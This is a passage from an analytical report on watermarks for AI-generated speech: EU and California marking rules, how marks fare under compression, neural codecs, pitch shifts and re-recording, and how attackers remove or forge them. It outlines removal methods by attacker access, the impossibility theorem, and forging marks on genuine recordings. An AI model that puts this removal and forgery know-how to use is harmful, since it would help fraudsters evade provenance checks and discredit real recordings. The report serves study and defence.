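| Signing keys | Signed metadata, with no rule on keys | Signatories keep keys confidential | Same, except where local use makes this impossible |

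In the final text, Bontcheva and colleagues use "will" for commitments that the authorities monitor and "encouraged" for purely voluntary measures. They encourage model providers to "implement watermarking at the model level", which they describe as introducing the mark while the system generates content. Both a mark in the weights and a separate step in the published code would fit that description, but any user can delete the separate step.

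The rule on removal is weaker still. Signatories with ordinary licences must prohibit users from intentionally removing metadata, while those with open-source licences need only say in their documentation that keeping it is good practice. Neither version covers watermarks, so CSM's developers, who ask users in a code comment to keep the watermark, already do more than this part of the Code requires. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that downstream users will comply.

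The exception for signing keys has a technical explanation. A hosted service can keep its secret key on its own servers, but a generator that signs files on a user's computer needs the key there, and a user who controls the computer can extract it. That user could then sign anything in the developer's name, including a false record that labels a genuine recording as AI-generated. The developer could keep the key and sign each file remotely, but then the model would no longer work offline, and users could delete the code that requests the signature. CSM's public watermark payload has a similar weakness.

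A developer who fully complied with the Code could therefore release an open generator with metadata that users can forge and a watermark that they can switch off. The required tests wouldn't necessarily reveal the problem, because they measure whether marks already in a clip survive. They don't measure the share of users who keep the marks, which the coverage formula also includes.

The Code could do more for the easy first check, because it requires signatories to make their readers work together by 2 February 2027. They could build a shared reader or a common way to route queries, or add a public signpost to each clip that identifies the right reader. By 18 November 2026, the European Commission had counted 103 signatories to the Code's section on marking, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Resemble AI, but not ElevenLabs, Alibaba or Sesame. Those three may still be complying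 with the Act in other ways, but the February deadline applies only to signatories.

### Systems and components

The Act exempts much free and open-source AI from its other rules, but not from Article 50. The European Commission confirms in its guidelines that providers of open-source AI systems must mark their output.

A developer who publishes a component, such as a model, dataset or tool for others to build into a system, has no duty under Article 50 if the release isn't itself an AI system. The Commission encourages such developers to add marking where feasible and proportionate. Whoever builds a system from the component and offers it under their own name becomes the provider and has to mark the output. The same applies to a company that modifies someone else's system, for example by training it further, and then offers the result as its own.

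For speech generators, the distinction between a component and a system matters a good deal. The Commission doesn't discuss open speech models, but it describes one typical provider as a company whose customers can use its application "without the need for modifications or additional components". By that standard, a release like CSM or Chatterbox, with weights and working code, looks like a system, while a weights file alone looks more like a component because it can't produce sound without a program to run it.

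If that reading is right, a developer could weaken its duty to mark by publishing less of the software while volunteers supplied the rest. Microsoft still offers the VibeVoice weights but has withdrawn the code for generating speech, so what remains looks more like a component than the original release did. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively.

### California's approach

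Two California laws cover parts of the supply chain where the EU relies on encouragement. SB 942, the California AI Transparency Act of 2024, applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. AB 853, which the governor signed in October 2025, moved SB 942's starting date to 2 August 2026 and added duties for other companies.

Under SB 942, a provider must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio its system generates, and offer a free tool that detects it. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must identify the provider, the system and its version, the time of creation and the individual piece of content, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. A 16-bit watermark such as AudioSeal's is far too short for that, so the provider would need a longer payload or signed metadata.

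The law also applies when a provider licenses its system to other companies. The provider must require by contract that licensees preserve the system's ability to add the disclosure. If it learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence. This works for a commercial licence between two identifiable companies, but it fits open releases badly because the MIT licence has no such condition and a developer doesn't know who has downloaded the model.

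From 1 January 2027, AB 853 prohibits websites that offer the weights or source code of generative AI systems for download from knowingly making available a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. Whether or not a model's original developer cooperated, this would affect Hugging Face, where a user reuploaded VibeVoice's larger model. The rule's reach will depend on what counts as knowing and on whether a model with an easily deleted marking step complies.

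From the same date, large platforms must look for provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, show users what they find, and not knowingly remove it. Makers of cameras, phones and voice recorders must offer a comparable disclosure for genuine recordings in devices first produced for sale in California from 2028.

### Duties that bind only the compliant

One objection is that people who commit fraud won't obey a marking law either, and no regulator can reach the copies already on their computers. Garina also considers enforcement of the EU rules uncertain even for the companies they cover, because much depends on how national authorities interpret them.

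Defenders reply that the law doesn't need to reach the fraudster because it targets developers, hosted services and download sites, which are far fewer and easier to identify, and which have money to lose. These companies decide whether a hosted service marks its output and what an open model does by default. A general duty to mark also removes a commercial penalty for doing so. ElevenLabs had to reassure customers that its watermark wouldn't get their work downranked or demonetised, and a user who dislikes Chatterbox's mark can choose an unmarked rival. If all the major generators mark their output, customers have less reason to switch.

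Under the coverage formula, with the other illustrative inputs unchanged, coverage would rise from about 50% to 63% if regulators got every open model to ship with a mark. But if everyone who made harmful clips with open models switched the mark off, coverage would be 36% however many models shipped with one, and all of it would come from hosted services.

The reply is therefore convincing for hosted services and for people who never change the settings. For open models, the law's benefit depends on how many of the people who make harmful clips keep the default settings. Neither the EU nor California can control that through a marking step that users can delete. The December draft of the Code was the only proposal that addressed this problem directly, by putting marks in the weights.

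## Do marks survive compression, editing and re-recording?

Clips rarely stay as the generator produced them. People convert them to MP3, trim them, send them through messaging apps and play them aloud where someone else's phone records them. All of this changes the samples that carry a mark, even though people aren't doing it to remove the mark. The share of marks that a reader can still find afterwards is the survival input in the coverage formula.

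Two research groups have compared existing watermarks without promoting one of their own. Wen and colleagues reproduced nine schemes with public code, including AudioSeal, WavMark, SilentCipher and Timbre. They tested the schemes on speech and singing with 22 kinds of distortion in 109 configurations, ranging from MP3 compression to re-recording and regeneration by other speech models. No scheme survived every distortion. The test was severe, though, because they treated each distortion as an attack and limited it only by sound quality. The distorted clip had to score at least 3 out of 5, or 4 in a stricter version, on ViSQOL, an automatic measure of how close a clip sounds to the original. A scheme could therefore fail because of a setting few people would choose.

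Kazempourradi and colleagues ran a milder test of whether marks survive routine file handling. They used ten kinds of processing: MP3 and AAC compression at three bitrates each, two kinds of resampling, a drop in volume and faint noise.

### Compression and resampling

MP3 and AAC compression does little harm to watermarks at ordinary bitrates. Both formats split sound into frequency bands and store each one with only as much precision as listeners are likely to notice, which can remove some of the inaudible detail that carries the mark. But the compressed file still approximates the original waveform, and the mark runs through the whole clip, so a detector can combine many weak traces of it. Developers also tend to include compression in the damage they simulate during training.

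After MP3 compression at 128 kilobits per second (kbit/s), a common default, Kazempourradi and colleagues measured a bit accuracy of 99.7% for AudioSeal and 100% for WavMark. AudioSeal's full 16-bit message was correct in 97.8% of clips. Perth, the mark that Chatterbox adds, did worse after the same compression, and its reader found the mark in only 83% of clips in the worst group. All of the reader's false positives, a rate of 4.3%, came from the two unmarked recordings described earlier.

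Compression delays the audio slightly, so Kazempourradi and colleagues lined up each compressed clip with the original before reading the mark. Someone who has only the received file can't do that, so these scores might have been too high. When the researchers repeated the MP3 and AAC tests without the alignment, bit accuracy was 99.9% for AudioSeal and 100% for WavMark. Both systems find the position of the mark themselves, so the alignment had not inflated their results.

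Compression damages marks more at lower bitrates. At 32 kbit/s, Brulec, Karawade and Kinzinger recovered WavMark's full message from 87% of clips and AudioSeal's from all of them (*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis*, 2026). At 8 kbit/s, where speech sounds plainly degraded, Chernin and Fetaya could not find WavMark at all but still found AudioSeal in about three-quarters of clips (*CRAW*, 2026). Differences in bitrate probably explain why Wen and colleagues list WavMark and SilentCipher as failing under MP3 compression, while Kazempourradi and colleagues read both without error at 128 kbit/s.

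Resampling damages a mark in a different way, by removing frequencies that carry it. A recording can hold frequencies only up to half its sample rate, so converting a clip to 8,000 samples per second removes everything above 4,000 Hz. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that AudioSeal's main version, which puts most of its mark below about 2,000 Hz, had a bit accuracy of 99.9% after this conversion. The version for live audio puts most of its mark between about 4,000 and 6,000 Hz, and its bit accuracy fell to 50.5%, which is no better than guessing. Making the mark stronger can't help when those frequencies are gone. At the stronger setting, the live version recovered 89% of full messages, and resampling accounts for nearly all the failures. If one of ten kinds of processing always destroys the message, the highest possible score is 90%.

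### Filters, cuts and noise

Filters also harm a mark most when they remove the frequencies it uses. Wen and colleagues found that most schemes tolerate the loss of low frequencies, but many fail when a filter removes high ones. AudioSeal depends more on low frequencies. When Brulec and colleagues filtered out sound below 1,500 Hz, AudioSeal's reader still detected a mark in 76% of marked clips but recovered the full message from only 0.5%.

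The gap between those two figures appears in many of these tests. A detector can combine evidence from the whole clip to decide whether a mark is present, but it has to get 16 separate answers right to recover the message. Processing therefore tends to destroy the message first, and a damaged mark may still show that a clip is synthetic when it no longer identifies the customer who made it.

Cutting a clip is a problem only if the remaining piece is too short or the software reading the mark depends on a fixed starting point. WavMark needs at least one second of audio. When Chernin and Fetaya removed 95% of each clip, which leaves half a second of a ten-second recording, WavMark's mark was nearly always lost. AudioSeal's mark survived almost perfectly when they cut the middle or the end, but rarely when they cut the beginning. They don't explain the difference. Wen and colleagues found that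 schemes repeating their message throughout the clip, such as Timbre and WavMark, resist cutting best. They describe a third scheme, Patchwork, as resistant in the text but as failing in their summary table.

Noise hides the mark under random changes to every sample, and the amount of noise matters because the mark is so faint. In the clips that Brulec and colleagues used, AudioSeal's mark had about 1/500 of the speech's power, and WavMark's about 1/2,300. They then added noise with 1/100 of the speech's power, audible as a steady hiss. This noise was about 5 times as powerful as AudioSeal's mark and 23 times as powerful as WavMark's. Detectors still found AudioSeal's mark in 52% of marked clips, but WavMark's in only 7%. With noise ten times weaker, Kazempourradi and colleagues saw little loss of detection for either mark.

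### Speed and pitch

Raising the pitch of a clip defeated all nine schemes that Wen and colleagues tested. Bit accuracy fell below 60%, even though the clips still scored above 4 for sound quality. A pitch shift multiplies every frequency by the same factor, so raising a voice by one semitone moves a component at 1,000 Hz to about 1,059 Hz. The speech remains easy to understand, but the mark is no longer at the frequencies where the detector was trained to find it.

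Software can also stretch a clip without changing its pitch, which disrupts the mark's timing. Timbre and Patchwork held up best against this, again because they repeat their message. Playing a clip faster or slower usually changes both timing and pitch. *NeuMark* (Wu, Huang and Toda, 2026) varied the speed between 0.8 and 1.2 times the original. Bit accuracy dropped to 51% for WavMark and 52% for AudioSeal, while the paper's new mark reached 82%.

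People speed up clips for short videos and change the pitch of voices for fun, so this weakness matters outside the laboratory. Neither Chernin and Fetaya nor Brulec and colleagues tested pitch shifts, which makes the weakness easy to miss.

### Phone calls and loudspeakers

Traditional phone networks carry speech at 8,000 samples per second, which rules out AudioSeal's live version, even though that version is suited to live calls. Internet calls often use the Opus codec, which can preserve higher frequencies but compresses more heavily when the connection is poor. *Ultrasound Watermark* (2026) describes a mark intended for catching voice scams on smartphones, and its results depended heavily on the codec. After G.711, the standard codec of digital telephony, the detector found 98% of marks. After Opus at 48 kbit/s, it found 8% of marks and wrongly reported marks in 50% of unmarked clips,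 so a positive result at that setting is evidence that the clip has no mark. Many internet calls use Opus at even lower bitrates.

A fraudster might also play a cloned voice from a laptop into a phone. A small loudspeaker reproduces low frequencies poorly, the room adds many overlapping echoes, and the microphone picks up background noise. Brulec and colleagues still detected AudioSeal's mark in 99.8% of clips after adding a single echo, but AudioSeal failed when Wen and colleagues simulated the full set of echoes in a room.

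They also tried real re-recording, with five marked clips for each scheme. They played the clips through a laptop's speaker and recorded them with a laptop's microphone:

- At half a metre, Timbre and WavMark were still readable, but most other schemes, including AudioSeal and SilentCipher, fell to about 50% bit accuracy.
- At 2.5 metres, only Timbre passed.
- At 5 metres, every scheme failed.

Switching to an external speaker or microphone made little difference, but Wen and colleagues point out that most marks had already been lost, so changing the equipment could have little further effect. Five clips are enough to show that most schemes did badly in this setting, but they give little idea of how results vary between rooms.

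If these results are typical, SilentCipher, which CSM uses, would not survive re-recording as the EU's Code of Practice asks.

### How neural codecs and noise suppressors erase marks

Neural codecs damage marks much more than older kinds of compression do, because they discard the original waveform and generate a new one that sounds similar. An MP3 file, by contrast, stores a rough copy of the original waveform.

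EnCodec, a neural codec from Meta, divides audio sampled at 24 kHz into 75 frames per second, each with 320 samples. A frame takes up 5,120 bits in an uncompressed 16-bit file, but EnCodec uses only 80 bits at 6 kbit/s. It converts the frame into a list of numbers and replaces that list with the closest matches from its learned tables. The marked and unmarked versions of a frame differ so little that they will often get the same matches. If this happens throughout a clip, the decoder produces identical sound for both versions, and no detector can tell them apart.

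Brulec and colleagues observe that watermarking and compression have conflicting aims, because codec developers want to discard anything listeners won't notice, including the kind of signal that watermark developers want to add. To see what a codec keeps, they made small changes to EnCodec's internal features, turned the result into sound, and encoded it again. At 6 kbit/s, a random change kept about 16% of its original strength, while a change of the same size that they had trained to carry a message kept about 38%. Some small changes therefore survive much better than others, and a developer can train a mark to use them.

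Existing marks mostly don't survive these changes. After one pass through EnCodec at 24 kbit/s, the lightest compression in these tests, AudioSeal's reader found every mark and recovered 65% of the messages in full. After four passes, it found 11% of the marks and recovered 0.6% of the messages. WavMark's reader found no marks after even one pass.

Noise suppressors cause similar losses because they are trained to keep speech and remove everything else. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) attributes the problem to the low energy of most marks, and proposes a mark that resembles speech closely enough to be louder without becoming noticeable. In tests by Chernin and Fetaya, two noise suppressors left AudioSeal's message readable in fewer than 5% of clips. However, Chernin and Fetaya first added noise either as powerful as the speech or about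 a third as powerful, so their figures are a better guide to a call from a busy street than to one from a quiet office.

Chernin and Fetaya also cite two 2025 studies with similar findings. Özer and colleagues (in the RAW-Bench benchmark) and O'Reilly and colleagues (in *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow*) both found that post-hoc watermarks fail under low-bitrate neural codecs, regardless of how the watermark hides the message. O'Reilly and colleagues found the same for noise suppressors.

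How much this reduces survival depends on how often clips go through such software. Chernin and Fetaya call it routine but give no figures. Noise suppression is common in video calls, whereas neural codecs appear mainly inside speech and music generators. A marked clip goes through a neural codec when somebody uses it as the voice sample for a new clone or as training data. In *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models*, Epple, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a music generator on recordings with AudioSeal marks. AudioSeal's reader could not distinguish that generator's output from the output of one trained on unmarked music. The researchers suspect the generator's codec had removed the marks.

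Suppose 80% of clips go through ordinary compression only, which 98% of marks survive, and the other 20% also go through a neural codec or noise suppressor, which 5% survive. Overall survival is then 79%, and coverage in the earlier example drops from about 50% to 44%. If the two shares were reversed, survival would be 24% and coverage 13%.

### Marks designed for neural codecs

In 2026, several groups published watermarks designed to survive neural codecs. Chernin and Fetaya built CRAW by modifying Timbre, which writes the same short message across the whole clip. They made four changes and measured the effect of each on 200 clips.

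They began by adding a neural codec called FACodec, along with other kinds of damage, to the training. This produced most of the improvement, which carried over to EnCodec, a codec they had left out of the training. But the mark also became much more intrusive, and the PESQ score for speech quality fell from 4.02 to 3.06. To recover the quality, they changed the reader to give more weight to the most informative moments of a clip instead of averaging all of them equally. They also removed the mark from the 10% of the spectrogram where it lowered the PESQ score most. The score rose to 4.09, but the mark became easier to destroy with TiCodec, a codec that compresses very heavily. Repeating each bit three times recovered much of the lost robustness, with a PESQ score of 4.01.

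NeuMark, by Wu and colleagues, runs speech through a neural codec, adds the message to the codec's internal features, and uses the codec's decoder to produce the marked clip. It spreads the message over all eight of the codec's layers of codes, so the mark consists of the kind of detail that codecs preserve.

The table compares both designs with older marks. Chernin and Fetaya report F1, a score that combines missed marks and false positives and equals 1 when there are neither. They set each reader to a false positive rate of 1%, so an F1 of 0.15 means the reader found about 8% of marked clips. Wu and colleagues report bit accuracy.

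| Processing | Measure | WavMark | AudioSeal | Timbre | New design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec, 6 kbit/s | F1 | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.07 | CRAW: 0.99 |
| TiCodec | F1 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | CRAW: 0.83 |
| Noise as powerful as the speech, then a noise suppressor | F1 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.12 | CRAW: 0.94 |
| EnCodec, 6 kbit/s | Bit accuracy | 50% | 61% | 57% | NeuMark: 98% |
| DAC, another neural codec, at 16,000 samples per second | Bit accuracy | 50% | 31% | 83% | NeuMark: 100% |
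| WavTokenizer | Bit accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | NeuMark: 54% |

The new marks survive neural codecs much better than older ones did, so the earlier failures don't reflect a fixed limit on watermarking. WavTokenizer remains an exception because it represents each frame with a single code, which leaves almost no room for anything except the speech.

NeuMark also greatly reduces sound quality. The version in the table has a PESQ score of 2.3 against the original recording, compared with 4.4 for AudioSeal. Much of this loss comes from the codec that NeuMark uses, and the score rises to 3.3 when Wu and colleagues compare the marked clip with an unmarked clip from the same codec. A generator that already ends in a codec decoder might therefore lose less quality from such a mark, but Wu and colleagues have not yet built NeuMark into one.

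Some methods add the mark earlier, while a language model is choosing the codes for the speech. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) describes one such method. When a codec processes a clip again, it tends to replace codes with similar ones, so the mark relies on patterns that remain after these replacements. After eight passes through a codec that the mark was not designed for, the detector still found more than half of the marked clips in 12 of 14 combinations of speech model and codec.

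### How far the test results can be trusted

The developers of a new mark usually choose the competitors, the kinds of damage and the measure of success for its tests. Each new mark beat a set of mostly older ones in tests of this kind, but Chernin and Fetaya did not test NeuMark, and Wu and colleagues did not test CRAW.

The choice of measure can change the result considerably. Three groups tested AudioSeal after EnCodec at 6 kbit/s. Chernin and Fetaya detected the mark in about 8% of marked clips, while Brulec and colleagues detected it in 60%, with a false positive rate of 3%. Chernin and Fetaya used the share of correct message bits to decide whether a mark was present, whereas Brulec and colleagues used AudioSeal's separate output for presence. Wu and colleagues measured a bit accuracy of only 61% under the same codec, so the message would look almost random even in clips where the presence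 output still detected the mark. CRAW therefore does lead AudioSeal at reading messages, but its advantage in recognising synthetic speech is smaller than it appears.

Descriptions of the damage can also mislead. Chernin and Fetaya could no longer detect WavMark after filtering out frequencies above 2,000 Hz. Brulec and colleagues still detected it in 88% of clips after filtering at 750 Hz, although the lower cutoff would seem to do more damage. The most likely explanation is that the first filter removed the higher frequencies completely and the second only weakened them.

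Training a mark on a particular kind of damage also helps it survive that damage, but doesn't guarantee that it will. In *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) kept the same design and changed only the training. Their mark had a bit accuracy of 78.8% after EnCodec when training included a broad mix of damage. This rose to 95.6% when the EnCodec examples in training all used the version in the test, and to 97.1% when those examples were also more frequent. Speech quality fell at each step. When they reduced the audio to 16,000 samples per second before applying EnCodec, bit accuracy stayed close to chance in all three cases, even though the broad mix had included this harsher treatment.

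A fair test therefore needs types of damage that the developers did not use in training. CRAW does reasonably well by that standard. Its F1 score was 0.97 with FACodec, which was used in its training. With two codecs that were new to it, EnCodec and TiCodec, it scored 0.99 and 0.83. AudioSeal had an advantage over WavMark in the EnCodec tests because its developers had trained it with EnCodec.

Most of these experiments also apply one kind of processing at a time. A cloned voice on a video call may go through a loudspeaker, a microphone, a noise suppressor and the Opus codec in turn, and a mark that survives each of them separately may not survive all four.

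### Looking for any mark at all

A general reader that recognised every kind of mark would save people from trying one company's reader after another. In *VoxWatermark*, Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how close the field is to having one. They applied ten watermarking methods to 60,000 speech clips in 25 languages and produced many distorted versions, totalling more than 126,000 hours of audio.

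AudioWMD, a general detector, was trained on examples of six marking methods. Given one marked and one unmarked clip, it scored the marked clip higher 88% of the time when the method was familiar, compared with 50% for random guessing. With three unfamiliar methods, including WavMark, it did so about 63% of the time. That second figure fell to between 53% and 54% after time stretching, background noise or EnCodec compression.

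These low scores are evidence that a general reader can't yet replace the readers built to detect each method's marks. Sedaghati and colleagues did not use those readers, so the scores are not evidence that the processing destroyed the marks.

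## Do marks withstand deliberate removal and forgery?

Compressing a clip to email it may damage a mark by accident, but someone trying to destroy the mark can pick the most damaging treatment, check the result and try again. Kazempourradi and colleagues state that their watermark tests measure whether marks survive ordinary distribution, not whether they are secure against a motivated opponent.

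An attacker may want to remove a mark, so that synthetic speech passes as unmarked, or to forge one, so that genuine speech looks synthetic. People who run an open model rarely need to remove a mark, because they can usually skip the marking step. Removal matters for clips from hosted services, clips that someone else generated, and any model with a mark in its weights. Forgery matters for every kind of release, and open code makes it easier because it usually includes the program that adds the mark.

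### How much the attacker can see

Researchers distinguish three levels of access:

- **No access.** The attacker can process a clip but knows nothing about the mark and can't run the reader.
- **Query access.** The attacker can submit clips to the reader and see its answers, but not how it works.
- **Full knowledge.** The attacker has the reader's parameters and knows the message it should find.

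Anyone with an account can query ElevenLabs' Audio Detector. Anyone can study the open marks AudioSeal, WavMark, SilentCipher and Perth more closely, because their implementations are public.

In *AudioMarkBench*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a test around these levels. They used AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark to mark 20,000 five-second clips in 25 languages and another 20,000 clips from English audiobooks. They tested AudioSeal's presence output and its message separately. Before any attack, every reader missed fewer than 1% of marks and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of unmarked clips.

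The tests for attackers with no access applied 12 kinds of ordinary processing. Tests at the other two levels of access need far more computing, so they used only 200 marked and 200 unmarked clips per mark from each collection. A ViSQOL score of 3 out of 5 or higher counted as good sound quality.

| Attacker's access | Removal | Forgery |
|---|---|---|
| None | Many edits failed, but neural codecs and Opus removed marks at good quality | Almost never worked |
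| Queries | Worked at good quality with many queries, except against AudioSeal's presence output in the main test | Worked only with a large loss of quality |
| Full knowledge | Removed every mark at good quality | Often worked at good quality |

Removing a mark is easier than forging one because the reader accepts only a small set of clips, and an attacker removing a mark only has to move the clip out of that set. For AudioSeal's message, the reader required at least 14 of 16 bits to be correct. Random bits meet that requirement about 0.2% of the time, so blind damage will often break a valid message but rarely create one.

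In the main query test, the quality of the altered clips kept improving as the attacker made more queries. After 10,000 rounds, the clips scored about 4.5 for WavMark and about 4 for Timbre and AudioSeal's message. Clips that got past AudioSeal's presence output stayed below 3. Part of this difference may come from the threshold, which Liu and colleagues set at 0.15 or lower instead of the default 0.5. An attacker with full knowledge removed every mark from every clip, and the resulting clips had average quality scores of 3.2 in one collection and 3.9 in the other.

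Marks on women's voices were easier to remove than marks on men's, both with full knowledge and in one of the query tests.

### Removal without any knowledge of the mark

Later work has mostly found marks easier to remove. In *Deep Audio Watermarks Are Shallow*, O'Reilly, Pardo and colleagues (2025) tested five marks against processing that requires no knowledge of them. After low-bitrate neural codecs or noise suppressors, detectors found at most 7% of the marks from four of the five schemes, at a 1% false positive rate. The fifth mark, which a vocoder adds as it generates the audio, survived some codecs better, with up to 44% still detectable, but noise suppressors removed nearly all of it. The researchers reset each detector's threshold for every kind of processing, so someone who doesn't know how a clip was processed would probably do worse.

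*Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* presents a mark designed to resist this kind of loss. The embedder uses a neural codec to encode the message in a speech-like version of the clip, then blends that version into the original where someone is speaking. The table gives averages over six programs that rebuild speech, including codecs, vocoders and a noise suppressor. False attribution is the share of clips whose decoded message was closer to another clip's message than to the one embedded in the clip.

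| Mark | Bit accuracy | False attribution |
|---|---|---|
| WavMark | 51% | 100% |
| AudioSeal | 53% | 96% |
| WMCodec | 59% | 94% |
| Timbre | 73% | 69% |
| VoiceMark | 91% | 28% |
| Feature-aligned | 97% | 11% |

The new mark wasn't trained on four of the six programs, but its bit accuracy with those four was still between 92% and 99%. (One of the four is the codec that the embedder uses, so it wasn't entirely unfamiliar.) After a change of pitch, the new mark's bit accuracy was 100%, while AudioSeal and WavMark were close to chance. In listening tests with 20 people, the new mark was about as hard to hear as those two.

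These are good results against an attacker with no access. The experiments didn't test attackers who could query or study the reader, or anyone trying to forge the mark, so they don't cover the levels of access at which AudioMarkBench found the older marks weakest.

### Who should have the reader?

A public detector lets a journalist or a voter check a suspicious clip, but an attacker can also use it to check, after each attempt, whether the mark is gone. Keeping the detector private denies attackers that feedback, but then hardly anyone can benefit from the mark. Limiting a public detector to yes-or-no answers doesn't solve the problem, because one of the query-based attacks in AudioMarkBench needed only those answers.

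The EU's Code of Practice mostly favours open access to the tools that read marks. Measure 2.1 requires providers to let the general public use their readers if the public may encounter their output. Bontcheva and colleagues let providers restrict watermark readers for free-form text to verified experts, because those readers are less reliable, but make no such exception for audio. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, says that fact-checkers currently have to upload images by hand to each company's checker, and that open access would let others build tools to do this automatically.

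Providers can offer detection through a published specification, downloadable software or a hosted service. A specification or downloadable program lets attackers make unlimited attempts in private, and may reveal exactly how detection works. With a hosted service, the provider can count queries and block suspicious accounts. The Code requires good cybersecurity practice where uncontrolled access could weaken the marks, and it encourages rate limits. AudioMarkBench found that the marks it tested held up well when attackers had few queries, which supports such limits.

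Other parts of the Code make limits harder to enforce. Newsrooms, researchers, educational institutions and several other groups must get free access with no cap on volume, so someone with a stolen university account could keep submitting clips. Providers must delete each clip right after checking it. They may keep minimal security data such as traffic logs, but without the clips they will find it harder to notice someone submitting many slightly different versions of one recording. Results must also indicate, where feasible, whether they rest on metadata or a watermark, so an attacker can learn from them what is left to remove.

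A provider could keep a second reader private as a backup, and Sedaghati and colleagues provide some evidence that this might help. They altered clips to fool each mark's own reader, then ran their general reader, AudioWMD, on the results. It ranked marked clips above unmarked ones 77% of the time in one test set and 70% in the other, compared with 63% to 64% on unaltered clips, perhaps because the tampering left traces. But AudioWMD did poorly against some query attacks. After one, it found only 4% of marks in the first test set, while an older general reader found 96%.

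Secret keys offer another compromise. *WAKE* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mark that only someone with the matching key can read. With *KeyBound* (2026), anyone can detect that a mark is present, but only a key holder can find out whose it is. This suits a public check for synthetic speech, but it doesn't stop removal, because an attacker can use the public detector to check whether a mark remains.

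### The argument that no mark can be secure

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, proved that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any mark even without access to its reader. They call a mark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without a significant loss of quality. A weak mark survives only a specified set of changes. Their theorem rules out strong marks if the attacker has two things:

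1. A way to judge quality, which gives any output a score between 0 and 1 for how well it meets the original request.
2. A way to make small random changes, each of which has at least some fixed chance, *e*, of preserving quality. Enough of these changes in a row must be able to lead from any good output to any other.

The attacker starts from a marked output and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping each one only if the quality is still at least as high as the original's. The output drifts through the set of good outputs until, after enough steps, it no longer depends on where it started, and so no longer depends on the secret key behind the mark. The detector is then no more likely to flag it than any unrelated output, so its chance of being flagged equals the false positive rate.

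A useful mark needs a low *f*, so most good outputs must count as unmarked. But under the theorem, a lower *f* also makes the attacker more likely to end up with an unmarked output.

The attacker needs a number of attempts roughly proportional to *t*/*e*. In the simpler version of the theorem, the attack succeeds with a probability of about (1 − *f*)/2, or 45% if *f* is 10%. The formula divides by two because this version assumes that the random changes work well only for outputs of at least median quality. With a broader assumption, the probability approaches 1 − *f*.

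### Do the assumptions hold for speech?

Zhang and colleagues tested their attack on three text marks and two image marks. It succeeded against all five with little loss of quality, but they did not test speech.

The text experiments depended heavily on judging quality. The model that proposed the changes wrote poorly, and when it wrote 40 texts by itself, GPT-4 rated the marked text much better every time. An attack on speech would therefore need a good judge too. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that asking a model to rate an output worked only for text, though they expected it to work for other media later.

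Software can score speech for intelligibility, likeness to a speaker and overall quality, as O'Reilly and colleagues did, but these scores don't always agree. The feature-aligned mark got 4.44 out of 5 on ViSQOL, second only to AudioSeal among six marks, but 3.03 on PESQ, far below AudioSeal's 4.37. An attacker who relied on one such measure could ruin a clip without noticing, or reject changes that nobody would hear. Listening to every attempt would avoid this but would take a long time.

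The assumption about small changes seems more likely to hold. People can say the same sentence with countless slight differences in timing and intonation, and any of them would serve a fraudster. O'Reilly and colleagues point out that post-hoc marks are faint disturbances that can't alter pitch, pronunciation or timing, so an attacker may not have to change much to remove them. Removing a mark in the timing or pronunciation itself would require bigger changes. The number of steps, *t*, that removal would take for speech is unknown. If it is very large, the theorem poses little practical threat.

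The attacker's own models can be weaker than the marked generator, so unmarked open models might help people remove marks from a hosted service's speech even if those models sound too poor to replace the service.

### What removal costs

Defenders of marking can accept the theorem and still argue that removing a mark takes effort and harms the sound. Zhang and colleagues themselves consider weak marks useful for making misinformation harder to produce and for tracing exact copies, but not for stopping a determined attacker.

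Removing marks degrades the sound, but often only slightly. In the tests by O'Reilly and colleagues that removed nearly all marks from four schemes, speaker similarity fell to between 0.63 and 0.88, on a scale where a nearly perfect copy of a voice scores 0.99. This loss is meaningful because likeness matters most in a voice clone. But estimated overall quality stayed between 4.6 and 4.8 out of 5, and a victim listening on a phone might not notice the difference.

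The effort needed to remove a mark deters casual users more than organised fraudsters. Developing a removal method takes skill, but once someone has turned it into a simple program, other people can use it with very little skill.

The effect on coverage depends on how often people attack the marks. Suppose, for illustration, that readers can find 90% of unattacked marks and 5% of attacked ones. Coverage in the earlier example, which was about 50%, would fall to about 40% if people attacked the marks on 20% of harmful marked clips, and to about 12% if they attacked 80%.

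### Marks on genuine speech

Forgery also makes the presence of a mark weaker evidence that a recording is AI-generated. Suppose someone secretly records a politician taking a bribe. An ally of the politician could add an AI company's mark to a copy, circulate it, and point to the mark as proof that the recording is fake.

In AudioMarkBench, forgers without full knowledge mostly failed, but that result applies only if the program that adds the mark is secret. If the program is public, forgers can use it to add valid marks themselves. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*, used Meta's released program to put valid AudioSeal marks on 30 out of 30 clips.

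In the earlier illustration, a reader found marks on 30% of synthetic clips and 1 in 10,000 genuine ones, a ratio of 3,000. If forgers also marked 1 in 1,000 genuine clips, the ratio would drop to about 270, which is still strong evidence. But forgers would concentrate on recordings that matter. If they marked 1 in 20 genuine clips in public disputes, the ratio for disputed clips would be only about 6. For someone who initially thought a disputed clip was 50% likely to be fake, a detected mark would then raise that probability to about 86%, instead of more than 99.9%.

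An unmarked copy of a marked recording doesn't show whether the recording is genuine, because someone may have added the mark to a genuine recording or removed it from a fake. A reliable record of which copy appeared first would help, but the copies alone don't show the order.

An attacker can also overwrite one mark with another. *Yours or Mine?* (2025) reports a success rate of nearly 100% for this attack. If both marks belong to speech generators, a detector still identifies the clip as synthetic but attributes it to the wrong company or customer. WAKE addresses this by keeping the first mark readable, with its own key, after someone adds more marks.

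### Marks that carry a signature

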